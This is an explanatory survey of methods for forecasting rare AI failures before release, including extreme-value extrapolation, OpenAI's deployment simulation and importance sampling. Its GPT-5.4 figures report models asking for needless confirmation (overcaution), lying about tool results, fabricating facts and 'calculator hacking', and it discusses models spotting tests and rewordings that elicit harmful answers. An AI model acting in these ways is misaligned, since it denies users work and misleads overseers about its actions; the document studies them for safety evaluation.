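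Before publishing their result, Betley and colleagues tested how predictable it was by asking researchers to rate how surprising various possible findings would be. The researchers rated the actual findings as very surprising.

Some later studies have found measurements that can be made before training and help predict its side effects. Zhao, Wu and colleagues measured how far each system prompt was from the model's default. They averaged the model's hidden states over 10,000 web texts with each of the two prompts, then calculated the angle between the averages. The larger this distance was before fine-tuning, the more the new habit tended to stay confined to its prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, so the distance accounted for very roughly half of the variation in the first and a third in the second. They recommend using the distance to rank prompts,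 but not to calculate how far a given habit will spread.

They also tested whether the distance causes a habit to stay narrow. Before teaching the new habits, they trained a model to respond to the playful mentor prompt as it would to its default prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The narrowness of cheating on coding tests then fell from 18.5 points to about zero, as they had predicted. The narrowness of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so a single measure of distance evidently does not capture everything that keeps a habit narrow.

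The design of a reward can also help explain a model's habits. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested models that judge whether a program has a bug, and varied a ratio in the reward, pr/b, between training runs. When the ratio was below 1, a coding model with 3 billion weights went from detecting 66% of the buggy programs to detecting none, while approving every correct program. With a ratio of 3, it detected 93% of the buggy programs but approved only 45% of the correct ones. A second model's behaviour changed in the same way at about the same ratios.

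Between these extremes, early training was misleading. With a ratio of 1.25, the coding model's detection rate fell from 66% to 26% in ten steps, then recovered to 39% by step 100. A developer who extrapolated from the start of that run would have wrongly predicted a collapse, but the ratio correctly separates this run from those that did collapse.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a model's hidden states for each of several traits, such as flattery. They then measured how much further along that direction the answers in the training data lay than the model's own answers. This difference predicted how much of the trait the model would show after fine-tuning on the data. A developer could use the method to predict that a dataset will make a model flatter users, but only if they thought to measure flattery, and nobody at OpenAI had a reason to measure mentions of goblins.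 Simulating ordinary use before release can uncover habits that nobody thought to look for, but only after training has produced them.

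## Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

A test without failures puts an upper limit on a network's failure rate but doesn't show where below that limit the rate lies. Two recent methods do produce a forecast. Jones and colleagues measured how close each test query came to causing a failure, then extrapolated to much larger numbers of queries. OpenAI has a new model reply to a large sample of old conversations and counts the failures. Both methods test the finished network itself, so they can detect behaviour that no other network shares, and neither requires knowing what causes a failure.

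### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A model might refuse two harmful requests in a test even if its chance of complying (the elicitation probability) is 0.001 for one and 0.000000001 for the other. The first request is far more likely to cause trouble later. When a model handles many queries, much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how high those will be.

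They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. A p of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, a p of 0.001 has −1.93, and a p of 0.5 has 0.37. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but scores can take any value, so extrapolating the score never leads to an impossible probability.

Let S(ψ), the survival function, be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, for high scores,

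ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To find a and b, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, these are the top 1%.

Now let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so ln(1/n) = aQ + b. Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, rearranging gives

Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

The paper gives ln n − b here, but the sign of b appears to be wrong. Q corresponds to an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(−Q)).

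Suppose that one test query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the scores lie on a straight line, it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in n, to 5.18 at one query in 10,000 and 3.89 at one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.006 and 0.02. A developer whose test found nothing much above 0.001 should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts. Multiplying p by ten each time would instead give 0.1 at one in 100,000 and an impossible probability of 10 at one in 10 million.

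In this example, a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4. With the sign of b as printed, the formula would give the one-in-100 query a probability of 0.97 instead of its known probability of 0.0001.

The same line gives the share of queries with p above any chosen level. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million has a p of at least 0.1. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries causes a failure when the model answers each once. This chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and it can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a p of 0.00001, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

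### Why the line might be straight

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values. Its central theorem is about the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, there are only three types it can be. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value above x is

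1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set its position and spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε if ε is tiny. The chance is therefore close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β.

The theorem does not determine which of the three types fits elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel by analogy with scaling laws, in which a model's average −ln p on text falls as a power of the computing used to train it. Like training, trying more queries and keeping the worst is a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the worst query might fall as a power of the number of queries, as it does in the example. The analogy is a reason to try the formula but doesn't prove it right.

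Even a Gumbel limit would not guarantee a straight line over a long range. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the bell curve's survival function bends downwards. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1% begins at 3.09. Extending a straight line through these points puts the start of the top 0.001% at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. If elicitation scores follow a bell curve, the method will therefore overestimate the risk.

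Underestimates are more dangerous, and they can happen when the test doesn't reach the part of the tail that matters. Suppose nearly all queries lie on the line, but one in a million contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the phrase, and its ten highest scores won't reflect it. The toy network that rejects one input in a million is an extreme case, because its p is exactly 0 for every other input. The scores for those inputs are minus infinity, so there is no line to fit.

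Fitting only ten scores also makes the forecast sensitive to chance. If the one-in-1,000 query in our example had a p of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would rise from 0.02 to 0.06, and with a p of 0.0005 it would fall to 0.006.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They ran these on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Sampling enough answers to measure tiny probabilities would have taken too much computation, so they calculated the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others to simulate deployment. For comparison, they used a "log-normal" method, which fits a bell curve to all the test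 scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The line's forecasts of the worst query's p were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method was usually fairly good but occasionally very bad. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's error by 0.68 powers of ten and the log-normal method's by only 0.08.

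The fitted line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it 50% of the time. But their forecast is the level that one query in n exceeds, and the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%. A perfectly placed line would therefore be too low about 63% of the time, so the 34% rate suggests that the fitted lines tend to run too high, which is better for a safety test than running too low.

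The advantage over the log-normal method was larger in forecasts of the share of queries above a danger level, where the average error was 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal method. For this forecast, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a single revealing word after the first part of the harmful sentence, because the probability of the whole sentence was usually too small to reach any level of interest.

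A model can give the same harmful information in many different words, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of real danger. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a revealing word. The line's forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest p in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. When every test query had a p below 0.5 but a later one reached at least 0.5, the line forecast this 75% of the time. The errors are smaller in this experiment partly because 500 samples cannot measure probabilities far below one in 500.

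The method also worked on inputs that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether to resist being shut down. The method's forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When the researchers combined results from ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended tasks.

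None of these tests extrapolated by more than three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six, though Jones and colleagues write that forecasting for billions of queries would take "only slightly more extrapolation". In one of their experiments, the forecasts were too high and the error grew with the distance extrapolated, so errors over six powers of ten could be much larger.

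### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model and deletes everything after each one. The new model writes the next reply. Another language model, the grader, then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release, with no extrapolation to rarer queries. After release, the team can check the forecast by running the same grader on the new model's real replies.

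The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The measured rates therefore describe only part of the models' use.

The sample size limits how rare a behaviour the method can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the limit as about one in 200,000 messages. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the team replayed users' messages from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. A behaviour that occurs in one in 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of that size.

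### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of its members looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team made after the release but could not have adjusted to fit the outcomes.

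These categories, selected from the 20, include some of the best and worst forecasts. The rates are per 100,000 replies. The error factor is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
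| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. If the forecast is 10 in 100,000, the real rate would typically be about 7 or 15, but could occasionally be 100 or more.

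A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would be more accurate than this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support their prediction (p = 0.66). Simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. For calculator hacking, assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of 3, compared with 21 for simulation.

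The other comparison was with OpenAI's usual safety test, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test did so in 7. These cases come from three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, simulation was right in 4 of 4 cases and the usual test in 2 of 4. Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremist content, where it found no failures in either the old or the new model and so predicted no change.

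The 13 cases include only behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Without that restriction, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test was right in 16. A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the figures for the 27 cases are a better guide to how often a forecast will be right.

Simulation predicted the rates themselves somewhat better than estimates based on the usual test did (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues calculated this after seeing the outcomes and correcting a mistake in those estimates, and they do not count it as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, had no statistically significant advantage (p = 0.13).

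Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that simulation can find behaviour nobody was looking for. It began with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release, an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour found it, so OpenAI could have discovered it before releasing the model. But finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence about how well the search would find rarer ones. The search also looks for misalignment, so it might miss a harmless habit like mentioning goblins.

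For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average and very likely at least ten times. The team found no new kind, which supports the prediction if, as they assumed, their search would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

### When the inputs change

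A simulation can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulated service differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to messages from its own users. Apart from sampling noise, any difference between its rates of misbehaviour in these replies and in its real ones must come from the simulated service. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to messages from GPT-5.2 users, which isolates the effect of the change in messages. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real services. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

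This is encouraging, since developers can improve a simulation but cannot control what people ask. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were versions of the same product released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how the method would perform on a new model with very different capabilities.

Forecasts were less accurate when they were based on older conversations, which differ more from current use. The team used three GPT-5 models to replay 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with earlier OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations, so outside researchers without access to OpenAI's data could still make rough forecasts. Even a gap of a few weeks may matter, because rates often varied more over time for a single model than from one model to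 the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods.

Models can also sometimes tell test prompts from real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate its failure rate in real use. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests. Jones and colleagues used queries written by a language model and did not check whether the models could recognise them as artificial.

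Models that work as agents are harder to test because they also receive inputs from tools, such as the contents of files. Letting an untested model act on real systems would risk causing the harm that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the code and records of what the tools returned before. When a separate model tried to tell real work sessions from simulated ones, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

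OpenAI has continued to use the method. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that simulations of its staff using the model showed more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of real use found an increase of similar size. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks by staff, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 did. The card cautions that outside users may give the model different kinds of work.

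Both methods assume that future queries will resemble the sample, but a change in the mix causes a larger error in a simulated rate than in a forecast of the worst query's p. A simulated rate is an average over all queries, so if the queries that cause most failures become ten times as common, the real rate will be nearly ten times the forecast. By contrast, if every high-scoring query becomes ten times as common, the worst of 100,000 queries will be about as bad as the worst of a million would have been. In our example, its p rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

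Neither method can account for a kind of query that is missing from the sample. The attacks in Jones and colleagues' tests did not respond to the model's answers, but a real attacker can study a refusal and try something else. Conversations with an older model contain few requests for things that model could not do. Developers can look for such queries by searching for inputs that make the model fail, but they may find failures too rare for any user to trigger, or miss a common one because they tried the wrong kinds of input.

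Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release. They could then refit the line as real queries arrive and estimate how many more the model can handle before a failure becomes likely. This forecast would use newer inputs and extrapolate less far, but an attacker could still make it obsolete by changing tactics.

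## Estimating events too rare for ordinary sampling

Replaying conversations, as OpenAI did, cannot reliably measure a failure that occurs once in a million replies, and forecasts from the riskiest queries depend on an assumption about the shape of the tail. Importance sampling avoids both problems in principle. A researcher changes the distribution to make the event common, samples from it, and then corrects the estimate for the change.

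### How reweighting works

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the distribution we care about, and q(x) its probability under the altered one. The probability of an event is the sum of p(x) over all the inputs that cause it. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so

probability of the event = sum of q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] over the inputs that cause it.

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, where an input contributes its weight, p(x)/q(x), if it causes the event and 0 if it doesn't. To estimate the probability, we sample from q, add up the weights of the inputs that cause the event, and divide by the total number of samples.

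The toy network rejects an input only if all three features are present, which happens once in a million inputs because each feature has a probability of 0.01. If we raise that probability to 0.794, all three features occur together about half the time, and each input that has them carries a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. In 1,000 samples, we expect about 500 rejections, with weights adding up to 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.000001, the correct answer. The typical error is about 3%, and ordinary sampling would need about a billion samples to be as accurate.

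Now suppose the network also rejects any input with a fourth feature, found in three inputs in a million. The true rejection rate is then about 0.000004. If our altered distribution never includes the fourth feature, the estimate stays at 0.000001 however many samples we take. Repeated runs would agree closely, so we couldn't detect the error from the results.

The theory excludes this case by requiring q to give some probability to every input that causes the event, but meeting that requirement is not enough in practice. If we leave the fourth feature at three in a million, the estimate is right on average, but mainly because about one run in 38,000 gives a result that is far too high, about 0.11. Nearly every other run still gives about 0.000001.

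### Rare single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of work on language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and called the problem low probability estimation. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, with each token sampled independently. They estimated the probability that a model would give a particular target token the highest score as the next token.

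Wu and Hilton chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured those probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One measures how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score on average, then makes the tokens that raise it more common in the samples. It treats positions separately, so it can overlook tokens that matter only in combination. The other takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score.

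The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary inputs, record the hidden states or scores, and estimate how often these would reach values that give the target the highest score. This doesn't require finding an input that produces the target. The better version splits each final hidden state into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real hidden states into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

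To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton divided the true probability by the estimate to get a ratio r, and calculated the loss r − ln r − 1. This is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. These are the averages over the eight kinds of input:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
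| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined hidden states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better partly because it does not assume that the two parts of a hidden state are independent. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more samples, its results stopped improving before they matched those of importance sampling. The random walk was the better importance sampling method on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

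### Scoring without the answers

If a search finds no input that produces the target, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero, and the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced every estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to fit the true probabilities of the other targets. An estimate of zero became b, a small but reasonable number.

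Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer with a real rare failure to estimate would not have true probabilities to fit. In July 2026, they published a re-evaluation that scored the unadjusted estimates, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling now did much worse, because its estimates for the rarest targets were often zero. In one test of the one-layer model, the two importance sampling methods had losses of 149 and 660, compared with 126 for recombined hidden states. (These losses are on a different scale from the earlier ones.)

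They also fixed a bug in the recombination method, which improved its results, and introduced a new method that searches the space of hidden states in stages. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised roughly equally, the new method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears a catastrophe may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, though this bias doesn't make it more accurate.

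In the re-evaluation, the "true" probabilities of very rare events are themselves uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a typical error of about 48%. This is small compared with the methods' errors, but Parulekar and Liu found that their method's advantage was concentrated among rare targets, where the measurement error is largest. Methods that work on hidden states may also count states that no real input could produce.

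### Rare answers to one query

Single tokens at a temperature of zero are a convenient but unrealistic test case, since a developer could block a dangerous token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer, in any wording, to one fixed query. This is the query's elicitation probability, and the randomness comes from sampling the answer rather than the input.

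Testing only a model's top-scoring answers can miss harmful answers that appear with repeated sampling. Llama 3.1 8B's top-scoring answers were harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but sampling 10,000 answers to each one produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made a modified version of each model that was more likely to give harmful answers. They sampled answers from the modified model, had another language model judge them, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Both probabilities are easy to calculate from the models' token probabilities. The modified model must be able to give every harmful answer that the original could, so they blended the two models' predictions or switched to the original partway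 through an answer.

With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about 0.0001. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. Overall, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The evidence for this is weaker at the lowest probabilities. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per query. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that none of those answers will be harmful, and the comparison excluded queries with no harmful answers. The sampled rates for the remaining queries with such low probabilities will therefore tend to be too high. Some estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion, and 10,000 samples cannot check them. The judge is another source of error. If it labels one in 10,000 harmless answers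 as harmful, it adds about 0.0001 to the estimate.

Using this method, Angell and colleagues also found that a query's exact wording can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. They had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to elicit harm. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. Under ordinary sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did soon produce harmful answers. Even an accurate estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to similar queries, though estimates for many queries can be used as the scores in an extreme-value forecast.

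### Approaching the event in stages

Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate small probabilities of failure, needs no altered distribution. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built a tool called RareTrap on this formula in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. One behaviour they studied was producing extremely long responses, usually at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets the first threshold at the length that the longest 10% of the responses exceed. It then takes a random walk from each of the 100 prompts that produced those responses, making small changes to the prompt and rejecting any change that brings the response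 below the threshold. This produces 900 more prompts with responses above the threshold, and the longest 10% of responses in the new set give the next threshold.

Each completed stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If there are four stages and 30% of the last set reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003. This takes 4,600 prompts, and ordinary sampling with that many would most likely miss the event.

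In a real run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. After 3,700 prompts, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.000335. RareTrap needs only a model's responses, so it works on models whose weights are secret.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases, running RareTrap five times in each. Its average estimates all fell within the 95% confidence intervals from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases covered.

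The prompts are also unlike anything a user would type. A program turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, using the token embeddings of a "surrogate" language model. Replacing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

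Subset simulation can miss a route to the event too. If a certain phrase makes a model generate text endlessly but similar phrases have no effect, prompts that produce moderately long responses won't lead the random walk towards that phrase. The method also requires a graded measure of severity. Response length is one such measure, but a response either mentions a goblin or doesn't, so researchers would have to define intermediate levels for that event.

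### Typical instances or any instance

A sampler that often produces a rare behaviour may still produce strange examples of it. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing methods find the instances that the original model would typically produce. They sampled 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and searched the billion responses for seven easily recognised behaviours, including swearing and mentioning goblins. They then chose 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour for which they had plenty of genuine examples, with probabilities from about 0.00001 to 0.1.

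Let p_S(y) be the probability that a genuine instance is the response y, and q_S(y) the same for the sampler's instances. Xun and colleagues used two scores, both versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

coverage = average of ln(p_S/q_S) over genuine instances,

realism = average of ln(q_S/p_S) over the sampler's instances.

Lower is better for both. To stop a single missed response from making the coverage score infinite, they capped each response's contribution at 50.

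Suppose a model's swearing takes two equally common forms, casual slang and insults, and a sampler reproduces the slang perfectly but never produces the insults. Someone who looked only at the sampler's output would see nothing wrong, and its realism score would be very good, at ln 2 (about 0.7). But its coverage score would be about 25, because every missed insult contributes 50.

None of the methods was both cheap and faithful. For one prompt, which asked what "get sandbagged" means, about one response in 18,000 contained the swear word that the test looked for. These are the scores of three samplers on that task:

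| Sampler | Model runs to build it | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on genuine instances | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best of many written instructions | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Model with altered hidden states | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

In the published examples, the genuine response and the fine-tuned model's response both explained the phrase and happened to swear. The sampler that used an instruction swore at the user, and the one with altered hidden states produced near-gibberish. Fine-tuning did best on this task, but it required the many ordinary samples that these methods are supposed to avoid.

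This matters for estimating probabilities as well as for studying examples. If a sampler mostly produces instances that the original model would almost never produce, those instances get tiny weights and the typical ones are missing, so the estimate will usually be too low. Xun and colleagues confirmed that samplers with lower divergences gave more accurate probabilities. Blending a sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues did, improved both scores.

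The main test used a very small model and responses of at most 50 tokens. But the methods that use less compute also had high divergences on models with around 30 billion weights, and every method did worse on two behaviours that only a language model could judge.

### Access, events and checks

The methods measure different events and need different access to the model, so their figures aren't interchangeable.

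| Method | Access needed | Event covered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Weights and exact input probabilities | One token comes top, over random inputs | 4.3 billion ordinary runs |
| Recombined hidden states (Wu and Hilton) | Hidden states and output weights | Same | Same |
| Stages in hidden states (Parulekar and Liu) | Hidden states and output weights | Same | Same |
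| Sampling from a modified model (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Judged answers to one fixed query | 10,000 ordinary answers per query |
| Subset simulation over prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Responses only | Severity above a threshold, over artificial prompts | Ordinary sampling in four cases |
| Samplers of typical instances (Xun and colleagues) | Token probabilities, and weights for some methods | A text pattern in responses to one prompt | A billion labelled responses |

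All these checks rely on ordinary sampling, so they can't test estimates of probabilities too small for it to measure. That limit is about one in a billion for a tiny model and much higher for a commercial one, and the methods are most useful below it. A developer could compare estimates from two very different altered distributions. At least one estimate is wrong if they disagree, but both could miss the same route to the event and still agree.

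Sometimes we can easily work out the probability of a behaviour even when finding an example of it is practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return an estimate of zero. A staged search would also fail, because finding an input whose hash is close to the target doesn't help find one that matches it. But if we treat the hash as random, we can deduce without sampling that each code has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

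## Calculating rare behaviour from the weights

In the hash example, we can deduce the probability because we know how the code is calculated. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on preventing dangerous behaviour in AI systems, wants to do the same for neural networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts mechanistic estimates, in which we deduce the rate from the network's structure, with sampling. Sampling is inductive, because we run the network on some inputs and assume that the others are similar.

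Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a rough calculation from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. ARC holds that a mechanistic estimate should be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing we know about the structure connects those 100 inputs with the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, there should be a reason, and the estimate should rise to 1 only when the calculation includes that reason.

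The advantage of deduction is clearest for very rare events. ARC imagines a program that checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million probability, the probability of a reported catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. But we can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply them. The result would be rough, because each condition would appear only about once on average. With 100 million runs per condition, the typical error in each probability would be about 10%.

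The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they occurred together once in a billion inputs, the true probability would be a billion times higher, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal this. We therefore need to determine independence from the model's structure, which is the difficult part for a real model.

### A network with ten weights

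ARC's *AlgZoo* collects tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for this kind of analysis. One family of networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest network in this family that ARC analyses receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it must give the position of the smaller one. The numbers come independently from a bell curve centred on 0.

The network has two hidden units and reads one number at a time. If ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, its equations are

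h₁ = ReLU(W_in x₀),

h₂ = ReLU(W_hid h₁ + W_in x₁),

scores = W_out h₂.

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activities of the two units after each number, W_in contains two weights, and W_hid and W_out contain four each. The network's answer is the position with the higher score. We can rescale the units so that the weights in W_in are 1 and −1 without changing the outputs.

Let a and b be the final activities of the two units. Multiplying out the equations gives

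a = ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and b = ReLU(rx₀ − x₁) if x₀ is positive,

a = ReLU(x₁ − qx₀) and b = ReLU(sx₀ − x₁) if x₀ is negative,

where p, q, r and s are the sizes of the weights in W_hid. In the trained network, p and s are at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. The score for x₁ minus the score for x₀ is

Δ = Bb − Aa,

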